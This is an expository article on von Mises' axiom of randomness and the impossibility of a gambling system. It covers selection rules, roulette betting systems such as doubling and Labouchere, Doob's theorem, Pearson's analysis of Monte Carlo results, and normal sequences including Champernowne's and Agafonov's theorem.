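# Von Mises' axiom of randomness and the impossibility of a gambling system: what the axiom guarantees and what it does not

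## What von Mises meant by a random sequence

The axiom of randomness is one of two conditions with which the mathematician Richard von Mises (1883–1953) defined a random sequence in 1919. It requires that no rule for choosing when to bet changes the long-run frequency of any outcome. Von Mises also called it the principle of the impossibility of a gambling system, because a roulette player who bets on some spins and sits out others follows such a rule. He built a theory of probability on the two conditions, but nearly all mathematicians now use a simpler set of axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. The problem of defining a random sequence remained, and Kolmogorov returned to it in the 1960s.

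Von Mises tried to settle what probability is a property of in his founding paper, *Grundlagen der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* ("Foundations of the Calculus of Probability", 1919), and in his 1928 book, whose English edition is *Probability, Statistics and Truth*. The textbooks of the time defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. Lecturing in Paris, von Mises (1932), in *Théorie des probabilités. Fondements et applications*, complained that "equally possible" can only mean "equally probable", which makes the definition circular. Many probabilities also have no equal cases behind them. A chipped die still shows a six with some regular frequency. An insurer puts the chance of surviving the year at 0.991, and von Mises asked whether that meant a thousand equal cases with 991 favourable ones, or ten thousand with 9,910.

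Von Mises started from the things people apply probability to, such as throws of dice, deaths in a population, and the velocities of molecules in a gas. In each of them, the same kind of trial occurs many times. He held that probability applies to such a series only if it is a collective (*Kollektiv*), an infinite sequence of outcomes that satisfies two axioms.

### The two axioms

Take a coin and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so that the tosses form a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The first axiom, convergence, requires that the share of ones settle down to a fixed value p, the limiting frequency:

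(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n → p as n grows without end.

Von Mises defended the use of infinite sequences by comparing them to infinite straight lines, which nobody has seen but geometry needs. A coin may show heads a million times in a row and still have a limiting frequency of one half, so no finite record can strictly contradict the axiom. In practice, a statistician checks whether the share of heads fluctuates less as the record lengthens.

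Convergence alone does not make a sequence random. In 0 1 0 1 0 1 … the share of ones tends to one half, as it does with a fair coin, but a gambler who bets on ones at the even-numbered places wins every time. Von Mises' 1928 book gives a less extreme example, a road where every tenth stone is large and the rest are small. If a traveller starts at a large stone and counts only every second stone, one in five is large instead of one in ten.

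The second axiom, randomness, excludes such sequences. It relies on the idea of a selection rule, which von Mises called a place selection. The clearest statement is in a 1940 address, where von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, wrote the rule as a function sₙ for each toss, with the earlier results as its input:

sₙ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 (bet on toss n) or 0 (skip it).

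The decision may depend on the number n and on everything that has already happened. It may not depend on xₙ or on anything later. The axiom then requires that among the tosses bet on, provided there are infinitely many of them, the share of ones tend to the same p:

(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) → p.

Suppose the first twelve tosses are 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0. The table applies three rules to them. The last, which von Mises gave as an illustration in 1940, is to bet on the first toss, then on each prime-numbered toss that follows a zero and each non-prime-numbered toss that follows a one.

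| Rule | Tosses bet on | Results | Share of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on every toss | 1 to 12 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 | 7 of 12 |
| Bet on prime-numbered tosses | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 0 1 0 1 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Bet after a one | 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 11, 12 | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 3 of 7 |
| Von Mises' mixed rule | 1, 3, 4, 7, 8, 10, 12 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 5 of 7 |

The shares differ a good deal, which the axiom allows because it concerns only the limit. A gambler could win five of seven bets with the mixed rule, but under the axiom he should not expect to keep winning at that rate.

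Another rule, closer to what gamblers do, is to bet on tails after nine heads in a row, in the belief that tails must be due. With a fair coin, nine heads precede only about one toss in 512, and the axiom requires that heads still come up on half of those tosses in the long run. Betting only on prime-numbered tosses is no better, and the bets become rarer as the game goes on.

Doob's joke comes from *Roots of Randomness*, a chapter of the logician Michiel van Lambalgen's thesis on random sequences. The chapter also describes a less obvious rule, in which a gambler tosses a second coin alongside the first and bets on the first only when the second shows heads. Intuitively, this should make no difference. But the function sₙ of 1940 does not include a second coin, and the case depends on the physical fact that no string or magnet links the two. Van Lambalgen concluded that whether such a rule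 is admissible, meaning that the axiom applies to it, is an empirical matter, whereas for rules based on primes or runs of heads the answer seems clear in advance.

Von Mises never defined exactly which selection rules are admissible. In 1919 he required only that the choice make no use of the differences between outcomes. The English philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) restated this as a requirement that a trial's place in the selection be independent of its result. Neither version specifies what counts as using an outcome or being independent of it, and the best-known early objection, that no sequence could satisfy the axiom, relied on this vagueness.

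For a die or a roulette wheel, the second axiom needs a slightly longer form. If we keep only the throws that show one of two chosen outcomes, say five or six, and apply a selection rule to them, the ratio of fives to sixes must not change. This form guarantees the usual formula for conditional probability, which, as van Lambalgen pointed out, von Mises had to build into the axiom.

### What the axiom is for

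Von Mises described the axiom in the language of gambling, but he wanted it so that he could derive the rule that if heads has probability p, two heads in succession have probability p × p. He held that every theory of probability must have some axiom from which this rule follows, and that the only difficulty was finding one general enough.

The derivation uses two selection rules. We pair the first toss with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, and calculate the share of pairs in which both tosses are heads.

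Start with the odd-numbered tosses, which open the pairs. Betting on these alone is a selection rule, so their share of ones tends to p. Among the first m pairs, then, roughly pm begin with heads. Next, bet on an even-numbered toss only if the toss just before it was heads. This is a selection rule too, since the gambler knows the earlier toss when he decides. The share of ones among these tosses therefore also tends to p, which means that of the pairs that begin with heads, a share p end with heads as well. Multiplying the two,

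The proportion of pairs that are double heads equals the proportion that begin with heads multiplied by the proportion of those that are double heads. As the number of pairs grows, both factors tend to p, the limiting frequency of heads, so the proportion of double heads tends to p × p.

For a fair coin, the probability that a pair of tosses gives two ones is one quarter. In the alternating sequence 0 1 0 1 …, the derivation fails at its first step because the odd-numbered tosses are all zeros. Every pair is a zero followed by a one, so double ones never occur, although ones make up half of the sequence. The axiom supplies the independence of successive trials, meaning that earlier outcomes do not alter the probabilities of later ones.

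The product rule does not follow for two separate coins. Each coin's results may form a collective even if the two sequences are linked, so von Mises had to assume that the collectives are independent. Kolmogorov's theory treats both cases the same way, by postulating that the probabilities multiply.

Von Mises' favourite demonstration in the 1940 address was a match played in sets of three games. Suppose a player wins each game with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. If all three games of a set are always played, he wins the set with probability p³ + 3p²q. In real play, a set ends early if one side wins the first two games, and the next set starts at once, so the same sequence of games is divided into sets differently. Does he still win the same share of sets?

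Whether a game opens a new set depends only on earlier games, so a selection rule may pick out the opening games, and the player wins a share p of them. He also wins a share p of the games that follow an opening win, so he takes p² of all sets in two games. The players split the first two games in a share 2pq of the sets, and he wins the third game in a share p of those. In total he wins p² + 2p²q of the sets, which equals p³ + 3p²q because p + q = 1. With p = 0.6, both expressions equal 0.648.

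Von Mises overstated his case when he claimed that rival theories could not even address this problem, since a mathematician who assumes independent trials can prove the same result in two lines. His better point was that the two shares are equal only because the games are random, so any theory that proves the equality must assume randomness somewhere.

### Whether probability needs the axiom

Van Lambalgen reversed the derivation. Suppose someone has no interest in collectives but interprets probability as limiting frequency and accepts the product rule for successive tosses of a fair coin. Then each of the four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 has frequency ¼. The pairs 10 and 11 are the ones that open with heads, so the odd-numbered tosses show heads with frequency ¼ + ¼ = ½. Of these two kinds of pair, those that also end with heads make up ¼ ÷ ½ = ½. The two selection rules from the proof therefore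 leave the frequency of heads unchanged, and this person has unintentionally accepted part of the axiom. Longer calculations show the same for more rules, and van Lambalgen was tempted to conclude that the sequence must be a collective in the full sense.

The last step does not follow from the product rule alone. Take a long-run record of a fair coin and overwrite every prime-numbered toss with heads. The share of primes among the whole numbers tends to zero (there are 78,498 below a million), so the overwriting changes no limiting frequency, either of single tosses or of blocks of any length. The product rule still holds for any number of successive tosses, yet a gambler who bets on heads at the prime-numbered tosses never loses. Van Lambalgen proved a more modest claim, which he also states, that anyone who applies the rules of probability to a sequence must assume as much randomness as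 the calculation requires. Von Mises wrote that people content with that much either rule out in advance every question their restricted randomness cannot handle or assume the missing randomness afresh in each problem, which changes only the presentation.

In *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), the philosopher of physics Louis Vervoort defends von Mises' frequency view but calls the randomness condition superfluous. He holds that a probability exists wherever repeating an experiment under the same conditions yields frequencies that stabilise to within a stated precision. His main argument is Donald Gillies' proof that stable frequencies satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms without a randomness condition.

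The proof does not settle the matter, because Kolmogorov's axioms require only that probabilities are not negative, that they add up to one, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add. The frequencies in 0 1 0 1 … meet all three requirements. None of the axioms connects one toss with the next. The product rule enters Kolmogorov's theory later, as the definition of independent events, and Kolmogorov remarked that independence is what sets probability apart from the general mathematics of measuring sets. Gillies' result and van Lambalgen's argument are therefore compatible, since van Lambalgen started from Kolmogorov's axioms plus the product rule.

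Vervoort still needs something to replace von Mises' axiom. He notes that a die always placed by hand with the one on top also has stable frequencies, and to distinguish such cases he suggests that "genuinely" random events must also be unpredictable. Von Mises' axiom was an attempt to define unpredictability, but Vervoort gives no definition.

An example that Vervoort takes from the philosopher Alan Hájek shows the practical difference. Someone tosses a coin on a train that shuttles back and forth, and the results run heads, heads, tails, repeating without end. Vervoort accepts a probability of 2/3 for heads, but only for an observer who records nothing except the results. An observer with a motion detector has a different experiment, in which the probabilities are 0 and 1. Von Mises would not have called 2/3 a probability at all, because someone who bets only on every third toss will always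 see tails. Vervoort's weaker requirement is enough for estimating the number of heads in a thousand tosses, but the figure of 2/3 is useless to a bookmaker offering odds on the next toss once a customer notices the pattern.

### A fact of experience

Von Mises took the axiom from the experience of gamblers, and neither tried to prove it nor thought he could. In the Paris lectures he noted that the regulars at Monte Carlo call a selection rule a *système à jouer*, a playing system, and said he based his theory on the failure of all such systems to alter a player's chances. He compared this to the failure of inventors who tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine. Physicists turned that failure into a principle, the conservation of energy, and gamblers had tried just as stubbornly to find a system. Hofer-Szabó's *The relative frequency interpretation of probability* quotes von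 Mises's last book, in which he pointed to the banker at the roulette table, who acts on the assumption of randomness and prospers.

Van Lambalgen thought the impossibility of a gambling system was closer to the second law of thermodynamics than to the first. Physicists can describe a being small and quick enough to break the second law by sorting fast molecules from slow ones, yet no engineer has made use of the idea. Mathematicians can likewise describe a list of exactly the winning tosses, but no gambler has had that list before betting.

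Either comparison makes the axiom look more general than it is. Conservation of energy holds for every physical process, whereas the axiom holds only for sequences that are collectives. In the closing pages of *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises gave mathematical statistics the task of investigating whether a body of data forms a collective or can be reduced to collectives. The sexes of newborn children fitted the definition of a collective well. Statistics of deaths and suicides did not form collectives as they stood, and neither did successive observations of a changing physical system. The losses of roulette players over a century are good evidence that the results of roulette wheels are random, but they are no evidence that a series of some other kind is.

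Von Mises' slogan was "first the collective, then the probability". He defined probability as the limiting frequency within a collective and held that it had no meaning elsewhere. He refused to discuss the probability that Napoleon was a mythical figure, because the question does not belong to a series of repeated observations, and for the same reason he allowed no probability of survival for a named person. Nor did he call a frequency a probability if it failed the second axiom, however stable it was. On the usual view, gambling systems fail at a fair wheel because each spin has the same fixed probabilities whatever came before. Von Mises started from the failure of the systems, and only on that basis granted that the wheel has probabilities.

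Karl Popper later defended the usual order, in which probability comes first and frequencies are derived from it. He held that a coin has a physical tendency to land heads. The law of large numbers shows that the set of sequences whose frequency of heads doesn't match this tendency has probability zero, so if probability zero is treated as impossible, the observed frequencies follow. Von Mises had already objected that treating probability zero as "does not happen" is itself a frequency interpretation, restricted to one value, and he saw no reason not to adopt it for all the others. Popper's approach promises to explain why frequencies settle down, which von Mises did not explain. But von Mises did not have to justify the step from zero probability to impossibility, and van Lambalgen observed that it is unclear what a justification would even look like.

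### When to bet, how much, and on what information

Von Mises used "gambling system" in two senses without noticing that they differ. Sometimes he meant a way of picking trials that changes the frequencies, and sometimes a way of improving a player's prospects of winning money. Besides choosing when to play, a gambler chooses how much to stake and what to look at before he decides.

Suppose a gambler always stakes one unit on heads at even money, winning a unit when heads comes up and losing one otherwise. By the axiom, the share of heads among his bets tends to p under any admissible selection rule. His average gain per unit staked, his edge, therefore tends to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. He cannot change this edge by sitting out tosses in this way, and with a fair coin it is zero.

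When stakes vary, the share of winning bets no longer determines the result. Suppose three gamblers bet on heads for two tosses, and the first toss lands heads and the second tails. The first gambler stakes one unit each time and breaks even. The second stakes three units and then one, and finishes two units up. The third stakes one unit and then three, and finishes two units down. The frequency of heads is the same for all three. Von Mises' formula includes the choice to bet or skip but not the size of the bet, and he apparently assumed that a system could make unlimited money only by finding tosses with a better frequency. The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in the 1930s that this assumption was wrong.

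The function sₙ takes only the number of the toss and the results so far. A roulette player can also see how fast the wheel is turning and where the croupier released the ball. The 1932 wording did not clearly exclude such observations, since it ruled out only dependence on the result of the trial itself and of later ones. The second coin in van Lambalgen's example is also outside information, though useless. If the speed of the ball gives some hint of where it will land, the same run of spins can be a collective for everyone who sees only the winning numbers and partly predictable for a player who times the ball.

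## Roulette and the betting systems the axiom excludes

A French roulette wheel has 37 pockets: eighteen red, eighteen black and a green zero. A player who bets one unit on red wins a unit if the ball lands in a red pocket and loses his stake otherwise, including on zero. If every pocket comes up equally often, red has the limiting frequency 18/37, or 48.65%. If he always bets the same amount, his edge is 2 × 18/37 − 1 = −1/37, so in the long run he loses 2.70% of the money he stakes.

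### Waiting until red is due

On 18 August 1913 a roulette ball at Monte Carlo landed on black 26 times in a row. *The Three Degrees of Ignorance* (Kucharski, 2016) describes gamblers crowding round the table and betting heavily on red, certain that the run had to end. Suppose a player turns this belief into a rule and bets one unit on red only after five blacks in a row. He knows those five results before he bets, so this is a selection rule, and if the spins form a collective, red has the frequency 18/37 among his bets too.

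In 100,000 spins he gets about 2,725 chances to bet. Red comes up on about 1,326 of them and black or zero on the other 1,399, so he loses about 74 units, or 1/37 of what he staked. A player who bets on all 100,000 spins loses about 2,700 units, and the patient player loses less only because he bets less often.

The statistician F. Downton found the same belief in several forms when he reviewed the literature on betting systems. In *Rational Roulette*, Downton (1982) describes players who look for a "sleeper", a number that has not come up for perhaps 111 spins, and bet on it for the next 35. Their chance of seeing it at least once in those 35 spins is about 62%, the same as for any other number. One author of betting systems advised players to make "hypothetical bets" during a losing run, to use up the losses before they bet real money, which is the same idea as the rule of the five blacks.

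Other players believe the opposite, that a result which has just come up is more likely to come up again. Downton tested a rule based on this belief on a published record of 20,080 spins, said to cover 31 days of play in Macao. The rule divides the numbers from 1 to 36 into six lines of six. The player waits until a line repeats and then bets on it, at odds of five to one. A player following the rule would have made 7,169 bets and lost 239 units, or 3.33% of the total staked.

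The loss is slightly larger than the expected 2.70%, but the difference is well within chance. At five to one, losing 239 units on 7,169 bets means winning 1,155 of them. The expected number of wins at a frequency of 6/37 is about 1,163, with a standard deviation of about 31. The player would have finished ahead on 14 of the 31 days, so anyone who judged the rule by a few evenings could easily have thought it worked.

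### Doubling the stake

The doubling system varies the stakes rather than the choice of spins. The player bets one unit on red, doubles his stake after each loss, and goes back to one unit after a win. If he loses three times in a row, he is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units down. He then stakes 8, and if red comes up he is one unit ahead. The first red always leaves him with a profit of one unit, however many losses came before it.

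The catch is that he needs money to keep doubling. A bank of 1,023 units covers ten bets, since 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. Let a cycle be a series of bets that ends either with the first red or with the tenth loss. The chance of ten losses in a row is (19/37)¹⁰, about 0.1275%, so the player wins one unit in 99.87% of cycles and loses 1,023 units in the rest. On average a cycle brings him

0.998725 × 1 − 0.001275 × 1,023 ≈ −0.31 units.

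The player loses about one cycle in 784. A cycle takes two spins on average, and Downton put the speed of the game at 30 to 90 spins an hour, so the first lost cycle comes after an average of 18 to 54 hours of play, depending on the speed. After a hundred cycles, he has an 88% chance of being exactly 100 units ahead. To double his bank of 1,023 units before losing a cycle, he must win 1,023 cycles in a row, and he has a 27% chance of doing so. Betting the whole bank on red at the start would have given him a 48.65% chance of doubling it.

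The figure of 0.31 looks unrelated to the 1/37 that a player loses with level stakes, but it is the same loss on a larger amount of money. The average total stake in a cycle is 11.31 units, and 11.31 ÷ 37 = 0.31. The player fixes each stake before the ball settles, so whatever has happened so far, the next bet costs him on average 1/37 of its size. Adding up the bets gives

average gain = −(1/37) × average total stake.

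This holds for every way of varying the stakes, as long as the number and size of the bets have upper limits. In a fair game, where red and black each have frequency ½, the edge and the average gain are both zero.

| | Ten bets, one zero | Twenty bets, one zero | Ten bets, fair game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank needed | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | 1,023 |
| Share of cycles lost | 1 in 784 | 1 in 615,000 | 1 in 1,024 |
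| Average total stake per cycle | 11.31 | 26.07 | 10 |
| Average gain per cycle | −0.31 | −0.70 | 0 |

A larger bank makes a lost cycle much rarer, but the average loss per cycle goes up, because the player now stakes more.

Gentler systems, such as the one named after the Victorian journalist and Member of Parliament Henry Labouchere, have the same flaw. In this system the player writes down a line of numbers, say 1 2 3 4, and stakes the sum of the two at the ends. After a win he crosses both out, and after a loss he adds the amount lost to the right-hand end. When he has crossed out every number, he is ahead by the sum of the original four, ten units. Because a win removes two numbers and a loss adds only one, he can complete the line while losing nearly two-thirds of his bets. At a wheel with one zero this takes about nine bets on average, by Downton's calculation. Sooner or later, though,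 a bad run raises the stake above the house limit or the player's capital, and the loss outweighs his earlier gains.

Downton thought using such systems was not always foolish. A gambler may care more about avoiding a loss in one evening than about his average result, and a system can make a losing evening less likely, though his losses will be heavier when they come. But no arrangement of stakes will improve his long-run average.

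If the bank and the number of bets are unlimited, the player is sure to win his unit in every cycle, even at a wheel with a zero, because the chance of waiting for ever without seeing red is zero. His average gain per cycle is then +1 unit. At a fair game with a limit of n bets, his average gain is exactly 0 however large n is, because he loses 2ⁿ − 1 units with probability 1/2ⁿ, which cancels his gains. Without a limit, no cycle ends in a loss, so nothing cancels the gains.

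He needs unlimited credit for this. At a fair game the winning stake is 1 unit with probability ½, 2 units with probability ¼, 4 units with probability ⅛, and so on. Each possibility adds ½ to the average winning stake, so the average is infinite. The same sum appears in the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a game with an infinite average prize. *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale* (Bru, Bru and Chung, 2009) describes how the French mathematician Émile Borel worked for more than fifty years on the puzzle and on systems that promise to make a coin-tosser rich. A gambler who began doubling on red at the first of the 26 blacks in 1913 would have had to stake 67,108,864 units on the next spin.

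The unlimited doubling system does not contradict von Mises' axiom, because the frequency of red remains 18/37 throughout. Ville's objection to the axiom was stronger because his gamblers vary their stakes without ever going into debt.

### A theorem in place of the axiom

Von Mises assumed that selection rules leave frequencies unchanged. The American mathematician Joseph Doob proved a version of this in 1936, starting from Kolmogorov's probability theory. Paul Halmos worked on the subject in 1939, and William Feller later included the result in his standard textbook on probability.

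Suppose the spins are independent trials, each with probability p of red. A player decides whether to bet on each spin by a rule that uses only the earlier results, and with probability one the rule selects infinitely many spins. Then the results of the spins he bets on are also independent trials with probability p of red. From his list of wins and losses alone, nobody could tell whether he had followed the rule or bet on every spin.

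The proof takes the first bet and then the later ones. Whether the first bet falls on spin n depends only on spins 1 to n − 1, and these tell us nothing about spin n. So the chance that the first bet falls on spin n and wins is p times the chance that it falls there. The first bet has to fall somewhere, so adding up over all n gives

P(first bet wins) = p × [P(it falls on spin 1) + P(it falls on spin 2) + …] = p × 1 = p.

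For a later bet, say the fourth, fix some pattern for the first three, such as win, loss, loss. Whether the first three bets gave this pattern and the fourth falls on spin n is again settled before spin n. The same addition shows that

P(win, loss, loss, then a win) = p × P(win, loss, loss).

The fourth bet therefore wins with probability p whatever the results of the first three, and the same argument works for every bet and every pattern. By the law of large numbers, the share of reds among the player's bets tends to p with probability one.

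The condition that the rule never stops finding bets matters for gamblers who quit while they are ahead. If a player goes home each evening after his first red, the share of reds among his bets, averaged over evenings, is about 68%, far above 18/37. But the evenings with a high share of reds are short, so over all his evenings he makes 37 bets for every 18 reds and loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per evening.

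Winnings are harder to analyse than frequencies because stakes may depend on earlier results. The mathematician Edward Thorp stated a theorem on how betting systems fail at unfavourable odds, but his proof outline apparently treated the amounts won or lost on different bets as independent. These amounts are not independent under the doubling system, where a gambler stakes 512 units only after nine losses in a row. *On the Failure of Gambling Systems Under Unfavorable Odds* gives a corrected proof that builds on the work of Doob and Feller.

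Von Mises' counterpart to Doob's theorem states that an admissible selection from a collective is again a collective with the same frequencies. *Roots of Randomness* gives a one-line proof. Applying a second admissible rule to the spins picked out by the first amounts to applying a single admissible rule to the original sequence, which by the axiom leaves the frequencies unchanged. Doob's proof relies on the independence of the spins instead of the axiom.

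Most mathematicians think Doob's theorem explains why gambling systems fail, since the wheel has no memory and everything else follows from that. Von Mises could not have accepted this. For him, as van Lambalgen puts it, the failure of systems was a "brute fact", and he could not start as Doob does, with a probability p attached to each spin before there is any collective. Doob also assumes that the spins are independent, which in terms of frequencies means that choosing spins by their predecessors makes no difference, so on this view the theorem assumes the failure of systems it is supposed to explain.

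Doob's theorem holds with probability one, so it allows exceptional sequences in which the selection rule does change the frequency. These sequences have total probability zero, but von Mises did not take probability zero to mean impossibility, because an outcome with limiting frequency zero may still occur infinitely often in a collective. So on his view the theorem alone could not rule out that an actual wheel would produce one of the exceptional sequences.

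These complaints are fair but limited, and they do little to weaken Doob's theorem. From one assumption about the spins, the theorem derives a result about every betting rule that uses only past spins. This is useful to a casino manager who can check that past spins on his wheel don't affect later ones.

### Frequency and payout

The axiom has no odds in it. A player could satisfy himself that the spins at some table form a perfect collective and still not know whether he will win or lose there. That depends on what the casino pays. If a bet wins with frequency p and pays b units for each unit staked, the edge is

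p × (b + 1) − 1.

The usual payouts at roulette would be fair if the wheel had no zero. A single number pays 35 to 1, two numbers pay 17 to 1, four pay 8 to 1, twelve pay 2 to 1 and eighteen pay 1 to 1. A bet on k numbers returns 36/k units for each unit staked, including the stake, and wins with frequency k/37. Multiplying the two gives 36/37, so the player's edge is −1/37 on all of these bets.

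This also rules out systems that cover a large part of the table. A player who backs both odd and black covers 28 of the 37 numbers, but both bets have the same edge, so the combination does too. Downton notes that in British casinos a player who bets on red, odd or the like loses only half his stake when the zero comes up. This rule changes the edge on those bets to −1.35% but doesn't affect the randomness of the spins.

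If a casino pays 11 to 10 on red, the player's edge becomes 18/37 × 2.1 − 1, or about +2.2%, and anyone who bets on red at every spin wins in the long run without a system. By the axiom, players cannot improve on 2.2% by choosing which spins to bet on, just as they could not improve on −2.7% before. The axiom rules out a better frequency of red, but it does not determine whether the payouts favor the player or the bank.

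The distinction also matters when a wheel is biased. On an American wheel with 38 pockets, a number that comes up once in 37 spins is appearing more often than it should, but a player who bets on it at 35 to 1 still loses on average. Kucharski credits the mathematician Stewart Ethier with seeing that a gambler should test whether a number comes up more than once in 36 spins, not merely whether the wheel is biased.

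### Pearson's Monte Carlo figures

Twenty-five years before von Mises published his axiom, the English statistician Karl Pearson tested whether roulette results were random. The newspaper *Le Monaco* printed the Monte Carlo results weekly, and Pearson hoped they would give him a huge, free supply of chance data. He had already tossed a shilling 25,000 times, and the tosses agreed closely with theory.

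At first the roulette figures looked consistent with chance. In *The Scientific Aspect of Monte Carlo Roulette*, Pearson (1894) counted 8,053 reds in 16,019 spins, where he expected 8,009 or 8,010. The standard deviation is about 63, so a gap at least this large would turn up in about half of all such records.

He then found that the counts of the individual numbers were too even. Their standard deviation over the month was 15.85, compared with a theoretical 20.87. Counted week by week, it was 7.2, compared with 10.34, and he put the odds against so large a discrepancy at about two million to one. The runs of colour were even less consistent with chance, with one deviation nearly ten times the standard deviation. There were far too many runs of a single spin, such as one black between two reds, and too few runs of two or three. A pupil and another helper tabulated two further fortnights of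 results, which were also extremely improbable.

Pearson concluded that "Roulette as played at Monte Carlo is not a scientific game of chance". He proposed that the French government close the casino and give its funds to the Academy of Sciences for a laboratory of probability.

In von Mises' terms, the printed record appeared to satisfy the first axiom but failed the second. With the zeros left out, half of all runs should end after one spin. In the newspaper more than half did, so a reader who selected only the spins right after a change from black to red would have found more blacks than reds. The overall frequency of red, 50.27%, did not reveal this.

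The wheels were probably not to blame. Kucharski reports that the journalists whom *Le Monaco* paid to watch the tables had found it easier to make the numbers up, and Thorp's *A Man for All Markets* (2017) adds that they did it at the end of each day. But both books appeared more than a century after the event. Pearson wrote in a letter to *The Spectator*, *Miracles in Games of Chance* (1894), that the publisher had assured him the returns were really those of the tables, and he seems to have suspected the croupiers.

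The figures fit the later story better. A worn or tilted wheel would make some numbers come up too often, so the counts would be less even than theory predicts, not more. Someone inventing results and trying to make them look random would be likely to alternate too much and spread the numbers too evenly. Another clue in Pearson's letter is that older returns from Monte Carlo and the Swiss spa of Saxon-les-Bains did obey the laws of chance. If only the reporting had changed, a gambler who bet on the newspaper's pattern at the casino would have had the same 18/37 chance of winning after a change of colour as after anything else.

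## Digits written down by a rule, such as Champernowne's sequence

If journalists really did invent the roulette results in *Le Monaco*, they switched between red and black too often. Simple counting gives a much better imitation of chance. Write out every block of zeros and ones, shortest first and in numerical order within each length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001 and so on. Joined together, the blocks begin

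0 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 …

This is the binary form of a sequence that the English mathematician David Champernowne published in decimal in 1933 (0.123456789101112…). It is normal, meaning that every block of a given length appears with the same limiting frequency. Zeros and ones each make up half of it, each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 appears a quarter of the time, and so on. Borel introduced normal numbers in 1909 and proved that a number chosen at random is normal with probability one. Proving that a particular number is normal is much harder. Nobody has done so for π or √2, and Manai (2026), in *On Normality Preserving Operations*, calls it a formidable problem.

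For Champernowne's sequence the proof is by counting. Among the listed blocks of length 20, for example, 101 appears at any given place within a block in exactly one eighth of the blocks, because the other seventeen digits run through all their combinations. It can also straddle two blocks, but only from 2 of every 20 starting places, and this share shrinks as the blocks get longer. The order of the blocks causes a temporary imbalance. Halfway through the blocks of length 16, every block of that length so far has begun with a zero, and only 48.9% of the first 1,441,794 digits are ones. The shortfall from 50% also shrinks to zero, though slowly.

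Anyone who knows the rule can calculate any digit directly. The entries of lengths 1 to k fill (k − 1) × 2ᵏ⁺¹ + 2 places, so those of lengths 1 to 15 fill the first 917,506. The millionth digit comes 82,494 places later and is the fourteenth digit of the entry for 5,155. That entry is 0001010000100011, so the millionth digit is 0.

A gambler can therefore work out digit n in advance and bet only when it is a one. This is a selection rule because it depends only on n, so Champernowne's sequence is not a collective. *Roots of Randomness* traces the general point to von Mises' 1919 paper, which contains the proposition that no formula can give the outcomes of a collective, because the formula would supply a winning rule. Von Mises thought his second axiom had no bearing on Borel's questions about digits. Borel might have agreed, since he wrote in 1909 that treating digits as independent is necessarily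 inexact when some law defines the number.

### Betting after a fixed block

The American mathematician Arthur Copeland, in 1928, and the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper independently proposed a weaker definition of randomness. They considered only systems in which the gambler bets on the toss after each appearance of a fixed block, such as 0110. A sequence counts as random if ones have the same limiting frequency p after every block.

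With p = ½, the sequences that pass are exactly the normal ones. The proof multiplies and divides frequencies, as in the product rule and van Lambalgen's reversal of it. Copeland worded the condition differently, requiring the right frequency among every second toss, every third toss and so on, with these subsequences independent of one another. Seiller and Simonsen report in *Agafonov's Proof of Agafonov's Theorem* (2020) that the Soviet mathematician Postnikov proved the two versions equivalent.

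The definition was attractive because critics were saying that no collective could exist, whereas this kind of random sequence certainly existed and anyone could write one down. Von Mises published a construction for values of p other than ½.

He still rejected the definition, for his usual reason that rules limited in advance leave some questions without an answer. One such question is how often ones come up on tosses 2, 10, 34, 98, 258 and so on. In a collective with p = ½, they come up half the time. Normality alone gives no answer, because these places, like the prime-numbered ones, are too sparse to affect the frequency of any block. In Champernowne's sequence they are the last digits of the entries 1, 11, 111, 1111 and so on, so they are all ones.

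### Machines with a limited memory

In 1968 the Soviet mathematician V. N. Agafonov showed that many more betting rules fail against normal sequences than the ones used to define normality. A machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states can carry out these rules. It reads the sequence one digit at a time, and each digit determines the machine's next state. The gambler marks some of the states and bets on the next digit whenever the machine is in a marked state. Betting after every 1 takes two states. So does betting whenever the number of 1s so far is even, which no rule based on a fixed block of preceding digits can reproduce.

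By Agafonov's theorem, a sequence is normal if and only if every such machine that keeps betting forever picks out a sequence in which ones have limiting frequency ½. If the original sequence is normal, the one picked out is normal too. The table shows some rules applied to the first 34 digits of Champernowne's sequence, which contain every entry up to length 3.

| Rule | Bets | Ones | Limiting frequency of ones |
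|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on every digit | 34 | 17 | ½ |
| Bet after a one | 16 | 8 | ½ |
| Bet if the number of ones so far is even | 14 | 9 | ½ |
| Bet on digits 2, 10, 34, 98, … | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last rule needs more than a finite machine, because the gaps between bets grow without limit.

One half of the theorem is easy. If a sequence is not normal, a gambler can exploit this by finding the shortest block with the wrong frequency and betting whenever all of it but the last digit has appeared. *A direct proof of Agafonov's theorem* (Carton, 2020) proves the other half by cutting the sequence into long pieces of equal length. If the machine starts in a given state and reads every possible piece of, say, a thousand digits, the digits it bets on behave, across all the pieces, like tosses of a fair coin, because it decides on each bet before the digit appears. Pieces in which the share of ones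 among the bets is far from half are therefore rare. The machine has only finitely many states, so if the pieces are long enough, those that go wrong from any starting state are still rare. A normal sequence contains all pieces of a given length equally often, so the bad pieces take up very little of it, whatever state the machine is in when it reaches them.

This works only because the pieces contain plenty of bets. A finite machine reading a normal sequence ends up in a group of states it cannot leave, and visits each of them a fixed, positive share of the time. A rule with unlimited memory may bet more and more rarely, and may be in a different state at the start of every piece.

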